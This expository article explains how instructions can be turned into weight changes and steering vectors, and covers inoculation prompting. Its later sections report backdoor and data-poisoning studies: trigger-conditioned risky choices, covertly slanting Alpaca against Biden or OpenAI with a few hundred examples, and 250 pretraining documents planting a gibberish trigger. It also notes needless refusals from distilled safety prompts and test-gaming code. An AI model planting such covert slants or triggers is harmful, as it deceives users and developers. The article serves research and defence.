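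The original proof covered a simplified block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every position in the text and to the arrangement of skip connections and normalisation used in real transformers. Many current models also lack the final bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) showed that *d* can instead go into the last matrix of the feed-forward network in Meta's Llama models, and into a list of scaling factors in Google's Gemma models.

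They tested the result on Gemma 3 1B, a small model with about a billion weights, using prompts such as one asking for a one-sentence Martian weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt and recomputed the weights before each new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the modified model chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. In a less precise 16-bit format, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, which rose to 100% with a numerically more stable version of the formula.

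The theorem applies to any prompt, including a meaningless one, and even to a model with random weights, because a matrix can always be adjusted to map one particular vector to another. It leaves open the harder question of why a single fixed change should work for every token of every answer, as a trained-in instruction requires.

### One change for many tokens

Suppose a second token has the attention output (0, 1) without the instruction, and the instruction again adds *d* = (0, 1). The result should be *W*(0, 2) = (4, 2). But the change computed for the first token has no effect, because (0, 1) is at right angles to *a*, so the result stays at (2, 1). Recomputing the change for each token would solve this, but that requires *A*, which the model can only produce with the instruction in its prompt.

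Dherin and colleagues therefore proposed fitting one change to many tokens. In Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), *Transmuting prompts into weights*, the same group developed this into a practical method. They run the model on example texts with and without the instruction, record *a* and *d* for each token *i*, and look for the matrix that comes closest to producing every *Wd* from its *a*. The least-squares solution, which they call a thought matrix, is

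$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W d_i\, a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

For the two tokens above, the second factor is the identity matrix and drops out. The sum of the two rank-one changes remains:

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix fits both tokens perfectly but fails on a third whose attention output is (1, 1). That vector is the sum of the first two, so the matrix applies the correction twice and gives (7, 3) instead of (5, 2). Adding the constant vector *Wd* = (2, 1) to the unchanged result works for all three tokens.

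| Attention output without the instruction | Result wanted | Change computed for the first token | Change fitted to the first two | Constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | (7, 3) | (5, 2) |

The constant vector works because we assumed that the instruction shifts every token by the same amount. When the shifts differ, the best single vector in the least-squares sense is their average, which Mazzawi and colleagues call a thought vector. This gives one reason why the existing method of making steering vectors by averaging differences in activations works. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a constant vector to a layer's output is the same operation as changing that layer's bias, so steering can also be seen as a change in weights.

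A matrix has an advantage over a constant vector because its effect can depend on the token, as a virtual prompt's must. The original rank-one change, for example, alters the first token and leaves the second alone, which no constant vector can do. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-one LoRA add-on as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

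Mazzawi and colleagues tested thought vectors and thought matrices together on Gemma 3 1B, fitting them to only five or ten examples per task. The table compares the original model with the instruction in its prompt to the altered model without it.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three one-digit numbers (% correct) | 100 | 100 |
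| Rewriting toxic comments (% toxicity left, lower is better) | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Translating single French words (similarity score, %) | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translating single Spanish words (similarity score, %) | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming capitals and countries (% correct) | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The altered model's rewritten comments were as clean as the prompted model's, with toxicity down from about 90%, but they kept less of the original meaning, scoring 62 instead of 68 for similarity to reference rewrites. On capitals, the altered model lost about two fifths of the prompted model's accuracy. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results for both translation and capitals as highly comparable to prompting, which is fair only for translation.

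New information was even harder to transfer. When the researchers put a list of 32 made-up entries into the weights, the model retrieved 91% of them if the questions were worded as in the fitting examples, but only 43% if they were worded differently. The fitted change relied on features of those particular questions, much as the matrix in the worked example worked for its two tokens but failed on the third. Context distillation has an advantage here because it can train on thousands of varied requests.

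### How evenly an instruction acts

In the worked example, the instruction shifts every token equally. *Steer Like the LLM* measured the shifts from a real prompt that told Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, and found that they were strong on some tokens and barely noticeable on others. The researchers then built steering methods that use a fixed direction in each layer but calculate the strength for each token from its activations.

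On instructions about format, a vector of varying strength worked much better than a constant one. Without the instruction, Gemma-2-2B happened to comply in 10.6% of cases. Adding a constant vector at one layer raised this to only 10.7%, while a vector of varying strength at the same layer raised it to 54.9%. The written instruction reached 66.8%. For flattery, a version acting on all layers produced activations that, from the tenth layer onward, were closer to the prompt's than those produced by other wordings of the same instruction.

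Constant vectors can still do well when the behaviour is simple. In a German-language test of Gemma-2-2B, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimised a short piece of text for each of 30 prompts and recorded how each text shifted the activations. The average of the 30 shifts, applied at double strength, produced the intended behaviour for 80% of the prompts, compared with only 63% when each prompt was given the vector from its own text. Averaging probably cancelled details specific to individual prompts and kept what the shifts had in common.

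The length of an instruction matters too. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, analysed a single attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel. Under certain conditions, shifting the activations of one existing token has exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding one token to the prompt. The shift is calculated for particular activations of the attending token, and the match gets worse as the token's activations move away from those. Matching the effect of several added tokens is also generally harder than matching the effect of one. A long system prompt with many separate rules is therefore less likely to reduce to one vector than a short request for a certain tone.

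A prompt may not be able to replace every change in weights. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) searched for prompts that would produce the same activations as a steering vector, and the results suggest that there may be none. If so, a change inside a model can put it in a state that no prompt would, and behaviour trained into the weights need not correspond to any written instruction. The exact formula avoids this problem only because it starts from a written instruction.

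### What fine-tuning adds to a model

All these methods calculate a change from the activations that a prompt produces. Developers usually fine-tune instead, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will produce a similar change. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what LoRA training had added to Gemma 3 12B. They trained the model on narrow tasks that taught it a more general concept. In one task, it learned to choose the cautious option in invented scenarios. In another, it learned distances from a city known only by a code name, and they then tested whether it could name the city.

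In one experiment, researchers trained a LoRA add-on at a single layer and recorded the vector it added to each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A LoRA add-on could add a vector in a different direction for every token, but in nearly all cases the vectors lay along almost the same line. The add-on had learned something close to a steering vector, although its strength could still vary from token to token.

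To check that this direction caused the behaviour, the researchers extracted it from the add-on and used it as a steering vector without LoRA. On a task that required the model to identify a mathematical function, in early layers the vector worked about as well as the add-on, though less reliably. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on the cautious-choice, city and function tasks. For the city and function tasks, however, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so they had already decided where it should act.

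Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents ideas such as caution and uses them for many purposes, so pushing it towards one of them changes its behaviour well beyond the training task. They compared the vector learned for cautious choices with the model's vocabulary. The closest matches included "lowering", "cautious" and words for reduction in Chinese and Russian, but also "clarinet". The vectors for the other tasks had no readable meaning. Training for the same function from different random starting points produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so the same behaviour can come from many different vectors.

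This account would explain why a trained-in instruction can carry over to requests unlike those in its training data. It applies most clearly to LoRA and to behaviour that one general idea can capture. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) relates fine-tuning to steering more generally, showing mathematically that small changes to weights and small shifts in activations have closely related effects. The researchers also trained shifts that could depend on the input and applied them after each block. Average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained numbers.

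Fine-tuning the feed-forward network does not alter what travels along the skip connection, whereas a shift applied after the block acts on the combined output of both routes. Training both kinds of change at once, with a constraint to stop them learning the same thing, improved results by up to 3.8% over training either alone.

### How a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour

A steering vector that is always present can still take effect only for certain requests, as a virtual prompt does. Wang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor. They trained a steering vector to make Gemma choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector to the last token before every answer, whether or not the trigger was there. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose as trained almost every time.

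Wang and colleagues tentatively explain this through the way attention selects information. The model compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. The better the match, the more the token takes in of the earlier token's value, a vector carrying that earlier token's information. They propose that the value of some token in the trigger happens to push the model towards risk, and that the steering vector alters the final token's query to match that token's key. Without the trigger, there is no such key to match, so the vector has little effect.

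Some invented numbers show how sharp the contrast can be. Suppose the final token can attend to ten ordinary tokens and one trigger token, and that all eleven match its query equally well, with a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so the trigger receives 1/11 of the attention, or about 9%. If the steering vector raises the trigger's score to 3 and leaves the others at 0, the trigger's share becomes

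$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 10} \approx \frac{20.1}{30.1} \approx 67\%$$

In a prompt without the trigger, the ten ordinary tokens each receive 10% of the attention, with or without the vector. The effect therefore depends on the trigger being in the prompt, and the vector only makes the model sensitive to it.

To test the idea, the researchers replaced the final token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working. So the altered queries are necessary for the backdoor, but the experiment did not show that the trigger's values play their proposed role. Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

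Work on another kind of backdoor also suggests that triggers use mechanisms a model already has. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a study by Lasnier and colleagues of models with a trigger that switches the language of the answer. The attention heads that the trigger activated overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. A virtual prompt about Joe Biden could work similarly, since any request about him contains tokens whose keys and values reflect the subject. This is an extrapolation, though, because a topic can come up in far more ways than a fixed trigger can.

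### Whether training finds the equivalent change

The theorem guarantees that a suitable change exists for each token. It does not show that training will find that change or, as Goldwaser and colleagues note, that the model performs anything like this calculation when it reads a prompt. Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer trained on linear functions, using the same examples they otherwise placed in its prompt. The resulting weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those calculated from the prompt. However, linear functions are very different from instructions in ordinary language.

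*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats" and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then used LoRA to train the student, which started as the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of these answers without the prompt. This is context distillation on requests unrelated to the instruction, yet students often named the teacher's preferred animal when asked for their favourite.

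Blank and colleagues compared the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher with the average shift that training caused in the student. If *h* stands for the activations, *s* for the system prompt, *s*₀ for a neutral one and *x* for a request, the two vectors are

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s \oplus x) - h(s_0 \oplus x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_0 \oplus x) - h(s_0 \oplus x)\big]$$

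During training, the student's vector turned steadily towards the teacher's. In students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

The researchers then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, but left the system prompt in place. Students picked up almost none of the preference. When the researchers removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the preference. Undoing the trained student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. At least in this setting, training changed the student in much the same way as the prompt changed the teacher.

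The same account predicted which instructions would transfer. Blank and colleagues measured how well a steering vector alone could make the original model favour each of 16 animals. The vectors for four of them, including raccoons and giraffes, had no effect, and student models did not learn those preferences from the numbers either. An instruction that a single vector captures poorly may still transfer by ordinary distillation, where the answers openly show the behaviour.

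The result also depended on how the researchers trained the student. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, students gained no preference beyond what the original model already had. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, mattered too. The preference transferred with Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, apparently because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and masked a weaker but consistent signal. Blank and colleagues note that another group did get the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but say they could not reproduce that result themselves.

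A student trained with plain gradient descent could predict the teacher's numbers about as well as one trained with Adam, even when it failed to pick up the teacher's preference. Two students can therefore fit the same training data equally well while only one learns the implicit instruction behind it. Training can also produce broader behaviour than the examples call for. *Conditional misalignment* cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models represent broad and narrow forms of harmful behaviour separately, and that fine-tuning produces the broad form by default.

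## What do developers use trained-in instructions for?

Developers first trained instructions into general assistants so that the models would be polite, helpful and careful without a long prompt before every conversation. They have since done the same with prompts for specialist questions, procedures for software agents, and step-by-step reasoning. In inoculation prompting, a more recent technique, they train the model on prompts that include an instruction to misbehave, which is meant to keep it from misbehaving in normal use.

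### Default conduct

Askell and colleagues distilled a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations before any tests existed to tune them on. None of the conversations included a refusal of a dangerous request, yet models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because they had picked up the assistant's general character. Distillation preserved much of this effect. When models continued 1,000 pieces of text, half of them toxic, the written prompt and the distilled one reduced toxicity by similar amounts. When the opening text was toxic, both reduced it more in larger models.

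Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. A model can copy the tone of an honest assistant and still be inaccurate about itself, for example by implying that it can book a flight when it can't.

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a narrower use. The developers put a short safety prompt, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before requests designed to provoke harmful answers. They then trained the model on its safer replies, with the prompt removed. For some types of risk, they used a more specific prompt that set out how to answer. For misinformation, the instruction was to refute the false claim first and then add context. These specific prompts improved safety more than the generic ones, according to a reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would.

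The method could make the model less useful on ordinary requests and more inclined to refuse them, so Meta applied it only to provocative ones. Even there, it sometimes turned a good answer into a vague expression of concern. Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only if the reward model scored it above the original. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that after training the safety prompts into the model, Meta still ran all the evaluations in its report with a written safety prompt, which made the model safer still.

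Meta used distillation to quickly get acceptable answers to hard requests, then improved the answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later methods start from a much longer document, which OpenAI calls a specification and Anthropic calls a constitution. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model receives the relevant part of the specification with each request and reasons about how the rules apply before it answers. The developers then remove the specification from the prompt and train on the request, the reasoning and the answer. This is still context distillation, but the trained model also learns to recall and apply the rules, whereas Llama 2 learned only from the finished answers. The developers then use reinforcement learning with a grader that can read the specification.

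Anthropic's character training, also described in 2024, gives the model a list of character traits, then has it write several answers and rank them by how well they fit those traits. Anthropic then uses the rankings to train the model further. By 2026 its researchers were also experimenting with documents that explain the principles behind Claude's conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with fuller ethical reasoning reduced unethical actions far more than examples of correct conduct alone, which suggests that explanation helps.

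### Task skills and working procedures

The medical prompt that Ye and colleagues distilled is only 75 words and contains no medical facts. It instructs the model to rely on established knowledge, consider the options and explain its choice. The safety prompt is about 160 words. Students distilled by the on-policy method were about 4 to 14 percentage points more accurate than models given the written prompts. Dropping such short prompts saves only about 100 to 200 tokens per query, so the higher accuracy is a better reason to distill them.

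Besides the students' extra practice, Ye and colleagues' testing method probably explains part of this lead. They saved a copy of each student every two steps over 50 steps of training, and averaged the test scores of the three best copies. The prompted model's score did not benefit from any such selection.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with medicine or hate speech. Without a prompt, Llama-3.2-3B got 30.7% of the yes-or-no safety questions right, which is worse than guessing. It may often have refused to answer or used the wrong format, and a prompt or a little training can correct that without improving its judgement.

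Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, often have a library of skills. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that the agent can load when it needs them. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, examined 3.35 million recorded runs and found that the agent loaded a skill and then continued working in only 3.2% of them. They therefore tried to train the more widely useful skills, such as debugging and code review, into the model.

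They selected good runs in which an agent had loaded such a skill, then removed the loading step and the skill's text but kept the agent's later actions. About 10,000 edited runs passed their checks. After training on these, Qwen3-8B's average score from an AI judge rose from about 2.3 to 3.5 out of 5 on tasks where the skill's text was unavailable. When the researchers trained the model on the same runs with the text left in, its score rose by only 16%, and it tried to load a skill in 44.5% of the tasks instead of 2.6%.

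Models trained only on the edited runs mostly stopped loading skills. This is a serious problem because agents still have to load skills that contain private information or instructions for one company's software. Liu and colleagues restored this behavior by adding one unedited run for every four edited ones, but this reduced the benefit.

| Model and training data | Change in average score | Loads a task-specific skill |
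|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | – | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, edited runs only | +54.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed runs | +42.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, before training | – | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, edited runs only | +16.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mixed runs | +7.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's headline gains are 54.4% for the smaller model and 24.8% for the larger one, which needed twice as much data to get there. Both gains come from training only on edited runs, so they don't apply to the mixed training that preserved the loading of task-specific skills.

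It is also uncertain how far the models learned the skills themselves. The trained Qwen3-8B beat the untrained one in 82.2% of comparisons on skills absent from its training data, almost the same as its overall 82.8%, so it may mainly have learned good general working habits from successful runs. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with an untrained model that had the skill's text in its prompt, so their results don't show whether training a skill into a model works as well as putting it in the prompt. They report no saving in tokens. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had also selected and edited the training runs, so its preferences could have influenced both the training and the scores.

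### Step-by-step reasoning

Yan and colleagues gave Alpaca a benign virtual prompt, "Let's think step by step", with reasoning tasks as the trigger scenario. They built the training pairs as they had for Joe Biden, but from school mathematics questions, and again made them 1% of Alpaca's training data. On 1,319 new problems, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, and the answers became more than three times as long. Adding the phrase to the original Alpaca's prompt raised accuracy to only 8.6%.

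Part of this advantage came from the training data, which contained worked reasoning from a stronger model. That model solved 57.9% of the test problems when given the phrase. Adding the phrase to the prompt could only help Alpaca use the ability it already had, while training also gave it hundreds of good solutions to imitate.

A control model trained on mathematics problems with the teacher's ordinary answers reached 6.1%, or 9.6% with the phrase written out. So training on the problems made little difference unless the answers showed the reasoning. The experiment cannot show how much of what Alpaca learned was when to reason and how much was how to reason.

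### Inoculation prompting

Training data often teaches a model something the developer doesn't want along with something useful. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated requests. The researchers repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example. When they tested the new model without that sentence, it almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. When they trained with a sentence about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

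This reverses context distillation, because the model trains with the prompt and then runs without it. The behaviour therefore tends to remain tied to the prompt.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word in the training answer a probability of 0.01. The loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, and the gradient on that word's score has size 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05 nats and the gradient to 0.05, about a twentieth of its former size. The prompt doesn't make capital letters more likely, so training still teaches the model to use them.

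Two further results support this explanation. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. Associating the name Alice with capital letters in a similar way had a weaker effect. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it generally was at preventing it afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth was a model without instruction tuning, which didn't follow the instructions.

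The more practical target is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may also start giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this spread in three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. They also prevented a backdoor with a similar prompt, an instruction to be malicious only when an unusual token appeared, without needing to know which token the attacker had chosen. A virtual prompt contains no unusual token, so a developer would have to guess its subject.

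Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation by training a model entirely on code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs, with instructions that asked for such code. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, probably because it still learned to follow instructions and write proper Python. Anthropic has used inoculation during the reinforcement learning of its production models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from that work that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

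The developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that asking a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Two of their six models also became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

A more serious problem is that the behaviour can return. *Conditional misalignment* describes GPT-4.1 models that learned to take on Adolf Hitler's persona when a question came with a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, they gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers put that sentence back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also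 took on the persona after "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only in response to very similar wording.

Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, seems to reduce the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers with the original inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. It gave none with harmless prompts of similar form. The benefit was less reliable in other models.

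In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts bring the behaviour back. Their inoculated Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Across many other prompts, the rate correlated at 0.89 with how closely the model's activations resembled those from training, and at 0.67 with the similarity between the texts. In a second experiment, on capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer therefore can't reliably identify the risky prompts by reading them.

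Tying the behaviour to an invented word has not solved this. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts related to the training context still increased misalignment without the word. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a LoRA add-on. They first train it to produce the unwanted behaviour, keep it attached and unchanged while a second add-on learns the task, and then discard the first. This can suppress behaviour that no prompt would produce, such as hate speech that the model refuses to write. The basic version also left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but the models retained less of what the researchers wanted them to learn.

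### Training in or writing out

Whether training in an instruction saves money depends on the instruction's length and how often people use the model. Ye and colleagues trained for 50 steps on 128 answers per step, with up to 512 tokens per answer, for a total of at most about 3.3 million tokens. Dropping a 100-token prompt would save that many tokens after about 33,000 queries. Dropping a 4,000-token prompt, closer in length to the one Askell and colleagues used, would do so after about 800. The break-even point comes later in practice, because training on a token costs more than processing one in a prompt, and services that store a processed prompt already avoid much of the cost of processing it again. A busy service could still quickly recover the cost of training in a long prompt.

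A trained-in instruction also keeps working when someone removes the system prompt, which matters for models that people download. The software for the MPT chat models inserts a safety prompt by default, but the operator can replace it with any text. Training in an instruction helps only if the model learns it well, and Askell and colleagues' contractors slightly preferred the model with the written prompt. A trained-in instruction can also affect requests it wasn't meant for, as the needless refusals at Meta and the neglected skills in Liu and colleagues' experiment show. Written prompts can have side effects too. The one that Askell and colleagues wrote made their smaller models worse at programming, although it helped the two largest.

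Written instructions are much easier to inspect and change than trained-in ones. People can readily understand a prompt, which Askell and colleagues counted as an advantage, and a company can publish one. A developer has to infer the effects of a trained-in instruction from tests, and the inoculated models passed the standard tests while keeping the behaviour those tests were supposed to find. Correcting a mistake in a trained-in instruction also takes longer. Meta only had to change code to move Llama 2's written safety prompt from the default to an example, whereas changing the distilled safety prompts would have required more training. A developer can easily withdraw a trained-in instruction if it sits in a separate LoRA add-on or if they have kept the earlier weights, but going back to those weights also discards everything else the model has learned since.

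Training instructions into a model therefore makes most sense for stable behavior that should apply almost everywhere and persist when an operator changes the prompt. Private information, rules that change often and instructions for one customer are better put in the prompt. Many developers will want to use both methods, as Meta did, though repeating a prompt that the model has already learned can sometimes do harm.

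## How few poisoned examples does it take to slant a model's answers?

Training can also slant a model's answers on a topic. Yan and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the 7-billion-weight version of Alpaca, which is small and weak by present standards. They trained a separate model for each of three topics: Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. The virtual prompt was an instruction to make the overall sentiment towards the topic "subtly more negative" where appropriate. They poisoned 1% of the training data, or 520 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples.

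To measure the slant, the researchers had ChatGPT write 200 open-ended test requests about each topic, worded differently from the training requests. ChatGPT also judged whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. The table shows the percentage of negative answers.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ordinary training | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
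| Alpaca, instruction written in the prompt | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca, trained on slanted answers to random requests (AutoPoison) | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca with the virtual prompt | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| Teacher, no instruction | 0.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Teacher, instruction written in the prompt | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

For Biden and OpenAI, the virtual prompt had far more effect than the same instruction written out for the same small model. For abortion, the gap between 25.5% and 32% could be chance with 200 answers.

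As with step-by-step reasoning, the virtual prompt probably did better because training gave Alpaca a stronger model's answers to imitate, whereas the written prompt left Alpaca to compose a slanted answer by itself. Extra practice on the topic doesn't explain the difference, because the control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same Biden requests, was negative only 8.5% of the time even with the instruction written out.

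Imitation also explains why the virtual prompt did not shift Alpaca's answers much further than the teacher's. Measured from each model's own starting point, Alpaca's answers shifted more than 90% as far as the teacher's on all three topics. A current model would probably follow the written instruction far better than Alpaca did, so the virtual prompt may work better than the written one only in weak models.

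Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest topic to slant because it was fairly new and rarely appeared in the underlying model's training text, whereas people have argued about abortion for decades. But the teacher's results with the written instruction follow the same order, from OpenAI down to abortion, so Alpaca may have copied the difference from the teacher's answers.

Positive slants also worked, although there was less room for change. Ordinary Alpaca was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of answers and about OpenAI in 82%, and virtual prompts raised these figures to 93% and 97%. On abortion, positive answers rose from 35.5% to 73%, compared with 83.5% for the teacher model when given the written instruction.

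The slanted models performed almost as well as usual on other subjects. GPT-4 rated answers to 218 unrelated requests on a scale of 1 to 10, and the model with the negative Biden prompt scored 5.0, compared with 5.1 for ordinary Alpaca. On requests about Biden, its score fell from 7.3 to 5.3, about as much as the teacher's did when it received the instruction. Although GPT-4 rated the slanted answers lower, Yan and colleagues found the bias in them hard to recognise without checking other sources.

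### Smaller doses and neighbouring topics

The attack also worked at poisoning rates below 1%. With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the training data, 26% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 examples, 40% were. The teacher's instructions limited each answer to under 100 words, so 52 examples contain at most about 5,000 words of slanted text.

The effect then levelled off. Training on 260 or 520 poisoned examples produced 44.5% negative answers, and 1,040 did not slant the model further. Yan and colleagues attribute the limit to the test requests, some of which leave little room for criticism, such as those asking under whom Biden served as vice president or what his key achievements are. The teacher's 44% fits this explanation. The number needed also depends on the instruction, since one that inserted a fixed line into Python code began to work only at about 260 examples.

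For each topic, the researchers also tested nine other topics to see whether the slant had spread. The largest change was in the model with the negative OpenAI prompt, whose negative answers about DeepMind, another AI company, rose by 5.3 points, from 6.2% to 11.5%. In the Biden model, negative answers rose by 1.5 points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 points for Donald Trump. In the abortion model, negative answers about euthanasia rose by 2.9 points.

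The average rise across all 27 comparisons was only 0.7 points, and with about 200 answers per topic, even the DeepMind figure could be due to chance. However, every test request was directly about one topic, so the results don't show what happens when a user mentions Biden in passing, for example in a question about the history of the Senate.

### Larger models

Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion weights made little difference to the slant. To train models of up to 65 billion weights, Yan and colleagues used LoRA, which produced less slant than full fine-tuning at the smallest size. The table shows the percentage of negative answers at a poisoning rate of 1%.

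| Weights | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0 | 61.0 | 16.0 |
| 13 billion | 35.5 | 56.5 | 16.5 |
| 30 billion | 39.0 | 65.5 | 21.0 |
| 65 billion | 40.5 | 72.5 | 28.0 |

Unpoisoned models of the same sizes changed much less. For example, between 11.5% and 15.5% of their answers on abortion were negative, so the poison added 3.5 points at the smallest size and 12.5 at the largest. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, a commercial model. After the researchers poisoned it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

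Two other groups also found that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), researchers used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of texts that contained a chosen phrase. A model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, mostly passages from books. Up to 100 of these (2%) were hostile answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter. On average, larger models learned the slant and other harmful behaviours faster, although Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

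Bowen and colleagues meant the Biden examples to represent careless data collection, such as when a company unintentionally slants a model by training it on news articles that lean one way. They added no ordinary answers about Biden or other politicians, so nothing in the training data offset the slant.

### Whether the number or the share matters

In Alpaca's training data, 52 examples are 0.1% of the total. If poisoning required the same percentage for models trained on far more data, it would become impractical, since 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is 260 million tokens.

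In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned data an attack needs grows with the training data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and concerned pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning.

The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Text is already visibly damaged when perplexity rises by 50.

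With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's when it was trained on its standard amount of text.

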